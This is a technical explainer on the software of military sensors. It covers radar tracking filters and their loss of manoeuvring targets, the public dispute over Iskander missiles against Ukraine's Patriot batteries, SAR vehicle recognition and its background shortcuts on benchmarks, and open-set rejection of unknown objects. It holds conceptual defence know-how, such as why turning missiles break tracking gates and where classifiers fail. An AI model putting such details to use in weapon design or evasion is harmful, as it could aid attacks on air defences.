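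The software uses the calculated uncertainty to set the size of the range gate. The bracketed term in the equation for *K* is the residual's expected variance, which equals *R* / (1 − α) in a settled filter. The gate commonly accepts echoes within about three standard deviations (the square root of the variance) of the prediction. If the motion model is right, this keeps 99.7 per cent of the target's echoes in any one direction. With the 50-metre radar, the gate extends 212 metres either side of the prediction for α = 0.5, and 474 metres for α = 0.9.

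Suppose the target begins to accelerate at 100 metres per second squared just after a look. Leaving measurement noise aside, the steadier filter's residuals at the next three looks are 50, 166 and 296 metres. The third echo falls outside the gate, so the software ignores it and carries the track forward at the old velocity. *P* grows when a look yields no measurement, so the gate widens to 256 metres for the fourth look, but by then the target is 609 metres from the prediction. The radar may still be receiving a strong echo from the missile, but the software no longer connects it with the track. The software has to start a new track, and it may attach the old one to debris inside the gate.

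The quicker filter would keep the target, because its residuals level off at a little over 100 metres. But if its gate is wider by the same proportion in all three dimensions, it encloses about eleven times the volume, and so about eleven times as many false echoes and neighbouring objects.

### Detecting a manoeuvre

The software can run a steady filter until the target seems to be turning, then raise the gains or the process noise. It can detect a turn by comparing each residual with its expected size. In the example, the typical residual is 71 metres. The first residual after the turn begins is 50 metres, which is ordinary. The second is 166 metres, which noise alone would produce in about one look in fifty, and the third is already outside the gate. A detector that triggers at two standard deviations will normally react in time, but noise will also trigger it in nearly 5 per cent of looks,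 or about three times a minute for every track. If the threshold is raised to three standard deviations, the detector reacts only after the track is lost.

Blair describes two faults of this approach. The filter responds late to a turn, because its gains stay low until the software has detected the turn. It also returns to low gains late, because with high gains it follows the target so closely that the end of the turn barely shows in the residuals.

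Blair's own design runs a steady alpha-beta filter continuously and estimates acceleration in a second filter. The software ignores the estimated acceleration below 4 metres per second squared, applies it in full above 6, and phases it in between the two. Blair simulated 200 runs with a radar that measured four times a second to within 8 metres and a target that flew straight except for a 15-second turn at twice the acceleration of gravity. His design tracked the target much better in straight flight than a conventional filter that also estimates acceleration, and about equally well during the turn. The simulated turn matched the maximum acceleration Blair had assumed when setting up the example.

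A second simulation shows the dependence more clearly. Blair added an assumption about the threat, that a target keeps a constant speed while it turns, and tried the filter on a target turning at four times gravity. The filter with this assumption tracked the turn best of those he compared, because the simulated target did hold a constant speed of 300 metres per second. An aircraft may do roughly that, but a ballistic missile diving through thickening air generally doesn't, and the assumption would then make the estimate less accurate.

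### Running several models at once

The *interacting multiple model* method runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with its own model of motion, instead of making a single switch between "straight" and "turning". One filter might assume a plain fall, another a steady turn, and a third a fall with large process noise. After each measurement, the software updates each filter's probability according to how well that filter predicted it, then averages the filters' estimates, weighted by these probabilities, to produce the track. Before each cycle, the software also mixes the estimates so that the turning model starts from a good position if the target begins to turn.

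In a simple case, a falling model has a typical residual of 71 metres, a turning model has one of 158 metres, and the turning model starts with a probability of 5 per cent. If both predictions miss by 200 metres, the miss is about eleven times as likely under the turning model, and that model's probability rises to 37 per cent. A second miss of the same size raises it to about 86 per cent. The track therefore shifts towards the turning model over two measurements, and nobody has to set a detection threshold.

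The designers still have to make threat assumptions when they specify which models are in the bank, how hard each allows the target to turn, and how often targets change from one kind of motion to another. The models' probabilities also always add up to 100 per cent, so if an enemy missile flies a corkscrew that none of the models describes, the software may still give the least bad one a probability near 100 per cent. To detect this, an engineer has to check separately whether even the best model's residuals are too large.

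Adding one broad model, with enough process noise for any turn the missile could physically make, covers much of what the other models leave out. Physics helps to set the limit. A missile that steers with fins gets its turning force from the air, and that force grows with air density and the square of the speed. The air is about 22 times as dense at 10 kilometres as at 30, so at the same speed the missile can turn about 22 times as hard, if its body withstands the strain. The engineer can therefore increase the process noise as the missile descends. However, the limit also depends on the missile's mass, fins and strength, which only the enemy knows for certain, and a missile with small steering rockets can turn without air.

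A broad model keeps the track well but predicts poorly, because the gate is wide and the velocity estimate is noisy while that model has most of the weight (see the table above). Better filtering can't remove the uncertainty about future turns. If a missile can accelerate sideways at 100 metres per second squared and the interceptor needs five more seconds to reach it, the missile may end up as much as 1,250 metres from where it would otherwise have been. The interceptor has to correct for this by steering in flight, so it needs fresh measurements and enough agility.

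### Iskander missiles and Ukraine's Patriots

Whether Russia has defeated Patriot by making its missiles manoeuvre has been publicly disputed since 2025. The dispute mainly concerns the Iskander-M, a short-range ballistic missile also known as the 9M723, along with the Kinzhal, a related missile launched from aircraft, and the similar North Korean KN-23. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman of the Ukrainian Air Force, as saying in May 2025 that these missiles manoeuvred in flight rather than simply falling. He said this made it harder for Patriot, "which calculates the interception point using software", to predict where they would be, though in his view interception was still possible.

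In August, the American Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported to Congress that Ukraine had "struggled to consistently use Patriot air defense systems" against ballistic missiles. The quarterly report, *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2025), attributed this to recent Russian improvements, including enhancements that let the missiles change trajectory and manoeuvre. According to TWZ, the inspector general's source for this passage was the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The report gives the examples of 28 June, when Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles, and 9 July, when it shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles. The passage does not specify how many of those 13 were ballistic.

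Nobody has shown publicly that a tracking filter failed. Investigators would need recordings in which the residuals grow as the missile turns, much as the Israeli recordings of 1991 showed the range gate drifting. No such recordings from Ukraine appear to be public. The argument that a filter failed therefore rests on officials' statements and interception rates, and some of the published rates are inconsistent with each other.

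The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Russia had modified the missiles to dive steeply or turn sharply near their targets. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* summarises the newspaper's figures, which come from Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Center for Information Resilience. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, analysed the same question in *Iskander*, using a dataset by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk.

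| Account | Period | Launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI | September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| RUSI | Early 2025, up to the summer | 128 | 20 | 15% |
| RUSI | June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37.4% |
| RUSI | 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 17% |
| Financial Times, via The Moscow Times | August 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| Financial Times, via The Moscow Times | September 2025 | – | – | 6% |

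The first row counts Iskanders and Kinzhals, the next two count Iskanders and KN-23s, and the October row counts only Iskanders. The Financial Times gives 37 per cent as the rate for August, while RUSI gives it as the rate for four months that include September. Both can be right only if the rate in June and July was above 37 per cent, or if the two datasets count different missiles.

The order of events also makes it hard to attribute the results to manoeuvring alone. Ihnat described the manoeuvres in May, and the inspector general's report covers April to June. In RUSI's figures, the share of launched missiles that were intercepted more than doubled in the following months, then fell. If manoeuvring explains the poor results early in the year, something else must explain the improvement in summer. A further change to the missiles around September could explain the later fall, but so could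 several other causes.

RUSI considers three explanations. One is that the Russians may be firing the Iskander on a steeper arc, so that it arrives faster and leaves the defenders less time. A missile that flies twice as fast can also turn with four times the force. The steeper arc reduces the missile's range, but RUSI notes that many recent targets lay within 150 to 200 kilometres of Russian-held territory, where range matters less. However, the PAC-3, one of the two Patriot interceptors that Ukraine uses, has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander, so it should be able to cope with sharp turns. RUSI thinks the other, the PAC-2 GEM-T, may be more vulnerable. RUSI judges this explanation plausible but unproven.

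The second possibility is better decoys. RUSI says reports of a software upgrade would fit this explanation better than a steeper arc, which needs little or no new software, but there is no concrete evidence for it. The last possibility is that Russia overwhelms the defence with many missiles at once. RUSI finds this unconvincing because Ukraine seems to do better against larger groups of Iskanders.

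RUSI also warns against treating any of these averages as the chance of stopping a given missile. In 273 of the 345 attacks in the dataset, Ukraine intercepted no Iskander or Kinzhal at all. Over the summer of 2025, six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. Some of the attacks without an interception hit places that none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries protected, so they are not evidence about Patriot's software. But even in places known to have a battery, such as Kyiv and Odesa, RUSI found that the interception rate trended downward and did not exceed 30 per cent in any month of 2025. Interceptions may be concentrated in a few attacks because batteries were absent or out of interceptors in the others, or because a manoeuvre that defeats the software would tend to defeat it for every missile in an attack.

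If manoeuvring is the cause, the assumption that failed was probably about how hard the Iskander turns, since its ability to turn was publicly known. RUSI cites a 2019 article by a Russian engineering association that described the trajectory as controlled and constantly changing. A designer who had read it would have known to include a turning model, but not how large an acceleration to allow for. The weakness may also lie outside the ground radar's filter. The PAC-3 carries its own radar and must hit its target directly, so even with a good track from the ground, it could miss because its onboard computer responded too slowly or because it could not turn hard enough.

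Later evidence has strengthened the explanation that low interception rates against ballistic missiles reflect a shortage of interceptors rather than poor prediction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* counts 148 ballistic missiles launched in October 2025, against 33 in October 2024, and more launches use up more interceptors. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), covering April to June 2026, describes high interception rates against drones and cruise missiles but "significant shortages of munitions to counter ballistic threats". On 2 July President Zelenskyy acknowledged that Ukraine lacked Patriot interceptors. A battery without interceptors cannot stop an Iskander, however well its software tracks the missile,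 so investigators cannot use a low interception rate to judge the filter unless they know which batteries had interceptors to fire.

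## How recognition algorithms decide what an object is

Once the software has a track, the classifier decides what the object is. It may use rules, templates or a trained model, and that choice determines what the designers must know about the enemy and where they store that knowledge.

Much of the published evidence on how well these methods work comes from *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) images of ground vehicles. In SAR, an aircraft or satellite carries a small antenna along a path, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. The images are sharp enough to show the outline of a truck, even at night or through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual recognition chain to a system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. The system first discards the parts of a scene that obviously contain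 no target, then removes natural objects that look like targets, and then classifies what is left.

### Rules on measured features

A feature is a number that the software calculates from the sensor data, such as an object's length or average brightness. In an image with 30-centimetre resolution, the software might outline each bright region, measure it, and apply the rule "a tank is 6 to 8 metres long and more than 3 metres wide". To set these few thresholds, the designer has to know the dimensions of the enemy's tanks and of everything else that might stand nearby.

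The condition for a usable speed threshold, *m* − *a* > 2*e*, also applies to length. If the measured length can be off by 60 centimetres, a length threshold can reliably separate two types of vehicle only if their lengths differ by more than 1.2 metres. A crew that straps fuel drums to the back of a tank may lengthen it by most of that amount.

Some features let the designer use geometry in place of missing data. A vehicle blocks the radar's view of the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow in the image. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the *depression angle*, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees, 8.2 at 17, 4.3 at 30 and 2.5 at 45. The designer can therefore write a rule about the vehicle's height, which the software calculates from the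 shadow and the aircraft's position. The rule can work at angles for which nobody has an image of the vehicle, but the calculated height will be wrong on a slope or where a tree hides the end of the shadow.

According to Zhou and colleagues, expert-designed features dominated SAR recognition from the 1990s to the 2010s. Statistical methods often set thresholds from examples, but people still chose what to measure.

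### Templates and physical models

With template matching, the designer stores images of each vehicle from many directions and does not have to choose features. The software compares a new image with every template, for instance by adding up the squared differences in brightness:

*D* = Σ (*z*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²

Here *z*ₖ is the brightness of pixel *k* in the new image and *t*ₖ is its brightness in the template. The software reports the vehicle whose template gives the smallest *D*.

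The library grows quickly. With one template for every 5 degrees of rotation, each vehicle needs 72 templates at each depression angle. Covering ten vehicles, each in three versions, at four depression angles takes 8,640 templates.

Even a 5-degree spacing between templates may be too coarse for radar. At 9.6 gigahertz, the wavelength is about 3.1 centimetres. If two reflecting parts of a vehicle fall within the same pixel, their echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on the difference in their distances from the radar. Moving one part about 8 millimetres further away lengthens its echo's round trip by half a wavelength, which turns reinforcement into cancellation. If the two parts are side by side and 30 centimetres apart, turning the vehicle by about 1.5 degrees is enough to cause this change. A bright spot in one template may therefore be missing from the next.

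The designer can also store a physical description from which the software calculates the expected echo. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, use a standard model that treats a vehicle as a set of *scattering centres*, the places that return most of the energy. The total echo is the sum of their contributions:

*E*(*f*, φ) = *E*₁(*f*, φ) + *E*₂(*f*, φ) + … + *E*_P(*f*, φ)

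In this formula, *f* is the radar frequency, φ the viewing angle and *P* the number of centres. Seven numbers describe each centre: its strength, two position coordinates, its length, its direction, and two more for how its echo depends on its geometry and on the viewing angle. Fu and colleagues extract 40 centres from every image, which is an assumption about the target. If a vehicle has fewer, the surplus points come from the background or from redundant parts of the vehicle. If it has more, the software loses information.

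Template and model methods require detailed knowledge of the particular vehicle, down to fittings a few centimetres across. To get this knowledge of an enemy vehicle, the defender may have to capture or buy one, photograph it from many directions, or reconstruct it from other intelligence. The information is stored in a data file that engineers can inspect and replace without rewriting the program.

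### Neural networks

A neural network calculates its own features. Its first layer typically slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image and produces high values wherever a simple pattern such as an edge occurs. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, and the last layer calculates a score for each class. Training on labelled examples sets the weights.

The designer no longer has to know the tank's length, but needs many correctly labelled images of it. Correct labels are hard to get because even experts find SAR images difficult to interpret. Fu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled part of a training set of images of ten military vehicles. An ordinary network correctly identified 86 per cent of the test images when 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong, 78 per cent when 40 per cent were wrong, and 55 per cent when 60 per cent were wrong.

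Training encodes the enemy's characteristics across the network's weights, often tens of millions of them. If a new version of an enemy tank is a metre longer, an engineer cannot update the network by changing one number, and has to collect new examples and train it again.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Most classifiers choose from a list of classes that their designers fixed in advance. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class. With two classes, A and B, and sensor data *x*, the probability of A is

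P(A | *x*) = P(*x* | A) × P(A) / [P(*x* | A) × P(A) + P(*x* | B) × P(B)]

P(A) is the *prior*, the probability of class A before the measurement. P(*x* | A) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data *x* if the object belongs to class A. Designers set the prior from what they know about how common each enemy type is, and the likelihood from what they know about how that type appears to the sensor.

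Suppose an object of a new type arrives, and its data have a likelihood of 0.001 under A and 0.00001 under B. With equal priors of 0.5, the rule gives

P(A | *x*) = 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.000005) = 0.990

The software reports class A with 99 per cent probability, although the data fit neither class. If real objects of class A usually produce data with a likelihood of about 0.2, these data are 200 times less probable than usual for A. The division removes that information because it keeps only the ratio between the two likelihoods. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the threat assumption that every object is an A or a B.

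Further measurements can make the error worse. If a second look gives the same likelihoods, and the designers treat the two looks as independent, the odds in favour of A rise from 100:1 to 10,000:1, and the software reports a 99.99 per cent probability that the object is A.

Template matching has the same weakness, because one template always has the smallest *D*, however large it is. Neural networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

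P(class *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The network calculates each class's percentage from the scores of all the classes on the list, and only the differences between those scores matter. A network that gives class A a score of 12 and class B a score of 7.4 reports 99 per cent for A, and so does a network with scores of 2 and −2.6. Software that must be able to answer "unknown" needs a separate check, such as a minimum likelihood.

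### The MSTAR benchmark

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition mainly on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images that two American military research agencies produced in the 1990s. The images show ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer, each centred in the image and surrounded by grass. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

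In the *standard operating condition*, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15. Fu and colleagues describe a version with 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images, in which the serial numbers show that the same ten individual vehicles appear in both sets. Each vehicle has 232 to 299 training images, or about one for every degree and a half of rotation if they are evenly spaced. Modern networks identify around 99 per cent of the test images, but they have learned to recognise ten particular vehicles from almost the same angle on similar ground, and an army would seldom have recorded the particular enemy tank it meets.

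The *extended operating conditions* make the test images differ more from the training images. In one, researchers again train at 17 degrees but test at 30 and 45, which shortens the shadow of a 2.5-metre vehicle from 8.2 metres to 4.3 and 2.5. In another, they train the software on one T-72 tank and one BMP-2, then test it on different versions of the same vehicles, using five other T-72s and two other BMP-2s.

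Fu and colleagues ran this test with 30 per cent of the training labels wrong. An ordinary network identified only 58 per cent of the images of unfamiliar versions. The same kind of network had scored between 78 and 86 per cent on the standard test with similar amounts of mislabelling, even though that test included ten vehicles instead of four. This suggests that the change of version alone lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more, but the wrong labels may have made the network unusually sensitive to the change. Fu and colleagues' own method, which adds scattering centres to the network's features and tries to detect wrong labels, reached 82 per cent.

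### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

A network can do well on MSTAR even when the vehicles have been removed from the images. In a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) cropped the images to 128 by 128 pixels and blanked out the central 96 by 96, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Shaya trained and tested a modern network on these frames, using three random starting points. On average, it named the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It scored 99.1 per cent with whole images and 98.5 per cent with only the central 64 by 64 pixels.

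This experiment shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Shaya cites an experiment that addresses this question, in which Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the test images of a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33, almost as low as the 27 per cent it scored when they masked the vehicle instead. Part of that fall may have come from the blanked areas themselves, since the classifier had never been trained on images with blanked areas.

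Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the image contributes to the network's score for the correct class. They divided each image into ground (G), vehicle (V) and shadow (S), and replaced different combinations of these with noise. If *v* is the score with only the listed parts intact, the contribution of the ground is

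⅓ [*v*(G) − *v*(none)] + ⅙ [*v*(G,V) − *v*(V)] + ⅙ [*v*(G,S) − *v*(S)] + ⅓ [*v*(G,V,S) − *v*(V,S)]

The ground's *Shapley value* is the average change in the score when the ground is added, over all possible orders of adding the three parts. In eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, the ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total. The most accurate network relied on the ground the most, with the ground contributing 50 per cent and the vehicle only 27 per cent.

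Li and colleagues found that the networks rely on the ground partly because, for each type of vehicle, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness is about the same in the training and test images. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the grass differs in height, density and moisture. When the researchers adjusted the ground so that this ratio no longer identified the vehicle type, the networks relied on the ground less, though the larger networks still used its texture.

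*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows the same weakness with an artificial pattern. A classifier trained on images with added background noise scored 99.3 per cent on test images altered in the same way, but 92.7 per cent on the original ones. A developer who tested only on the altered images would not have seen the difference.

### New scenes

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR benchmark partly because MSTAR has only one type of scene. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The team reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that each appears in two coordinate systems, and counts 97,375 in one of them.

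Adding more scenes did not remove the shortcut. When all five scenes appeared in both the training and the test images, Shaya's network identified 63.3 per cent of the vehicles even though a square of 80 by 80 pixels covered them. Guessing would have identified 2.5 per cent. The network may have relied partly on shadows that extended beyond the square. At 15 degrees, a vehicle two metres high casts a shadow 7.5 metres long. If each pixel covers 12 to 15 centimetres, the square extends only about five or six metres from the vehicle's centre.

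Shaya's second test makes it unlikely that shadows are the main explanation. Shaya trained the network to recognize the vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the city, the factory and the woodland.

| Part of the image used for training and testing | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
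| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A vehicle still casts a shadow in a new scene, but the ground around it is different. In the new scenes, accuracy with the surroundings alone almost disappeared, and removing the surroundings raised accuracy by eight points. The network trained on whole images had therefore been relying on the ground, which caused errors when the scene changed.

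Removing the surroundings recovered only eight of the 74 points of accuracy lost on whole images. The surroundings' true effect may be larger, because a typical vehicle's 45-by-45-pixel bounding box fills less than a third of the 80-pixel square, and the rest still shows surroundings. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from changes in the vehicle's own signature. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and trees that block the radar's view of a vehicle, and treetops whose echoes overlap the vehicle's in the image.

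### New angles and sensors

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing other conditions between training and testing. The table shows four of the networks they compared. ConvNeXt and HiViT are general image-recognition networks. SARATR-X is a version of HiViT pretrained on many SAR images, and HDANet is a network designed for SAR that also separates the vehicle from the ground.

| Change between training and testing | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X | HDANet |
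|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 86.8% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Different radar frequency band | 88.4% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 47.3% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 32.7% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 12.3% |
| Training on only a sixth of the directions around the vehicle | 21.1% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 16.4% |
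| Simple scenes to complex scenes | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The results in the first row probably overstate how well all four networks perform. Liu and colleagues divided the images into training and test sets at random, and images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so many test images have a close match in the training set. The drops further down the table are still too large for this to be the only cause.

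ConvNeXt lost about eight points when the images came from another frequency band, but 75 when they showed the vehicle from an unfamiliar side. A defender who has recorded an enemy vehicle only from the front would therefore gain more from images of its sides and rear than from images in another band.

Shaya examined depression angles more closely, using the same number of training images in every comparison. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39 per cent when it differed by 30 degrees and 26 per cent when it differed by 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In tests at 45 degrees, accuracy was 71.0 per cent when all the training images were taken at 30 degrees and 63.9 per cent when they were divided between 15 and 30. The result might be different with many more images at each angle,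 which Shaya did not test.

Another experiment by Shaya produced the error from the Bayes example in real radar data. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, but on images of ten other types only at 15. When Shaya tested it on those ten types at 60 degrees, it identified 9.0 per cent of the images correctly and assigned 89.5 per cent to one of the other 30 types. It would have identified 22.4 per cent correctly if it had been trained without 60-degree images of any of the 40 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the general look of a 60-degree image with the types it had been trained on at that angle.

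Military users could easily end up with such a collection. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle but may have images of an enemy vehicle from only a few. If the same effect occurs, the classifier will tend to label an enemy vehicle seen from a new angle as friendly.

### Larger pretrained models

Labelled radar images are scarce, so developers often train a network on a large general collection first and then adapt it to the vehicles of interest. The SARATR-X network, for example, was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images, a task that requires no labels.

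Liu and colleagues, whose group developed SARATR-X, found that it was more accurate than HiViT but did not narrow the gap between familiar and new conditions. SARATR-X scored almost ten points higher than HiViT in familiar conditions but less than four points higher in new scenes, so a change of scene lowered its accuracy by 77 points, compared with 71 for HiViT. ConvNeXt, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, coped better with new depression angles. HDANet was the most accurate of the four in new scenes, despite a lower score in familiar ones.

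Shaya's results are less favourable to SARATR-X. After the vehicle was removed from the images, SARATR-X still identified 79.2 per cent of those in MSTAR and 67.5 per cent of those in ATRNet-STAR, four to six points more than ConvNeXt. The two models were about equally accurate on whole images, so the standard score would not reveal that SARATR-X had learned more about the ground. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of an image teaches a network to reproduce ground texture, but has not tested this. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and ConvNeXt 22.8, the reverse of the order Liu and colleagues found, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the training. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem of new scenes in either study, although they tested only one such model.

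### Results from military use

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, reports a similar failure in the US Air Force. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that had performed well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

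The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in this trial. Nobody can tell from Simpson's account which change caused the failure, and he did not say how many images the Air Force used. The result is still plausible, because a change of depression angle alone reduced the ATRNet-STAR networks to similar accuracies, and a softmax formula can produce high confidence even when none of the classes fits. An operator who trusted the program's confidence figures would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications but got about 75.

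Evidence from current drones is less precise. In a 2026 Air Force Times article by Katie Livingstone, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate without published counts. It also concerns whether the software can find and lock on to a vehicle at all, which the benchmarks don't test because their images already contain one. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

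The same article cites Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, an American system that analyses images from drones and satellites. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The article does not give the analysts' accuracy in those conditions, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the software rather than to images in which nobody could have recognised the target.

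## What the software does with an object it was not designed for

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will label a new enemy weapon as a known one, sometimes with 99 per cent confidence. In *open-set recognition*, the software must identify objects from the known classes correctly and label all others "unknown". These two tasks conflict because a stricter test for accepting an object as known also causes more of the known weapons to be labelled "unknown".

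### Ways to reject an unknown object

The simplest way to handle an unfamiliar object is to set a threshold on the classifier's confidence. If no class reaches, say, 90 per cent, the software labels the object "unknown". This works for an object halfway between two known classes, which would get about 50 per cent for each. It fails for an object that matches no class well but matches one much better than the rest, because softmax, the function that converts the classifier's scores into percentages, uses only the differences between scores. An engineer can avoid this error by setting a minimum for the score itself, though a network may give a high score to a kind of object absent from its training data.

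Engineers can also measure how far an object lies from the known classes. Suppose the missiles in one class fly at 1,200 metres per second on average, with a typical spread of 50, and are 8 metres long, with a typical spread of half a metre. The software measures distance in spreads and rejects any object more than three spreads from the average. An 8-metre missile at 900 metres per second is six spreads away, so the software rejects it. But it accepts a new missile with the same speed and length and a different warhead, because it measures only speed and length. A neural network has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The network learns features that help separate the known classes in training, and these may leave out whatever distinguishes a new class.

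*OpenMax* combines class scores with distances. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. For each known class, engineers average the scores of the training examples that the network classified correctly. They measure how far each example lies from that average and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve used for extreme values, to the largest distances. When a new object arrives, the software uses the curve to estimate whether the object's distance from the average is unusual for the class. It lowers the class's score accordingly, adds the amount removed to a separate score for "unknown", and applies softmax to all the scores, including the one for "unknown".

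If an object scores 6 for class A and 1 for class B, ordinary softmax gives A a probability of 99.3 per cent. A simplified OpenMax that adjusts only the highest score would move part of A's score to "unknown", depending on how far the object lies from A's average. If the object is so far away that the software moves 90 per cent of the score, A's score falls to 0.6 and "unknown" gets 5.4, which makes "unknown" 98 per cent probable. If the distance is ordinary and the software moves only 2 per cent, A's probability is still 98.9 per cent.

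Gao and colleagues note that OpenMax does not need a confidence threshold set by hand. Engineers still have to choose how many of the largest distances to fit the curve to, and this choice changes which objects are labelled "known" or "unknown", much as a threshold would.

The last common method is to train the network on synthetic unknowns. Gao and colleagues use a second network to generate artificial examples of the known classes, keep the ones that the classifier gets wrong, label them "unknown", and retrain only the classifier's last layer. In an earlier version, engineers retrained the whole network, which then learned to distinguish artificial examples from real ones, and this helped little with real unknowns. In Gao and colleagues' test, the new version rejected 96.08 per cent of unknown signals, about two points more than plain OpenMax and three more than the earlier version. The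 method relies on new objects resembling the classifier's mistakes, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. A new weapon could also fall in the middle of a known class, and the procedure discards artificial examples from there because the classifier gets them right.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually report how well software separates known from unknown objects as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The software gives each object a score, *r*, for how familiar it looks. The measure is then

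AUROC = P(*r* of a known object > *r* of an unknown object) + ½ P(the two are equal)

for one known and one unknown object picked at random. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

A weapon system has to use a single threshold, and AUROC does not give the error rate at that threshold. Suppose one detector scores 90 per cent of unknown objects below every known object and the other 10 per cent above every known object. A second detector scores every unknown object above the bottom tenth of known objects and below the rest. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.9. If each threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of known objects, the first detector rejects 90 per cent of the unknown objects and the second rejects none.

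### Recent results and their "unknown" objects

*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that recognises aircraft from *range profiles*, which show how strongly the parts of an aircraft at each distance from the radar reflect its signal. The test used simulated profiles of twelve types of aircraft, with added noise and one to four kinds of jamming, and treated nine types as known and three as unknown. With OpenMax, the network accepted 99.75 per cent of the known aircraft and had an accuracy of 96.29 per cent on the known types. Its AUROC for distinguishing known from unknown aircraft was 90.53 per cent.

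Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of the unknown aircraft the network rejected. If the acceptance rate for known aircraft and the AUROC come from the same score, the network could have wrongly accepted anywhere from about 9 per cent of the unknown aircraft to all of them. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft also followed bell curves of equal width, it would have accepted about 83 per cent. A threshold that accepts almost every known aircraft is likely to accept many unknown ones too.

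The three unknown types also came from the same simulation as the known ones, with the same radar settings and kinds of jamming. Zhao and colleagues divided the twelve types in a fixed order and report only that division, so treating a different three as unknown might have given a different result. They do not make clear whether they retrained the network without the three types. If they did not, training had already adapted its features to the "unknown" aircraft.

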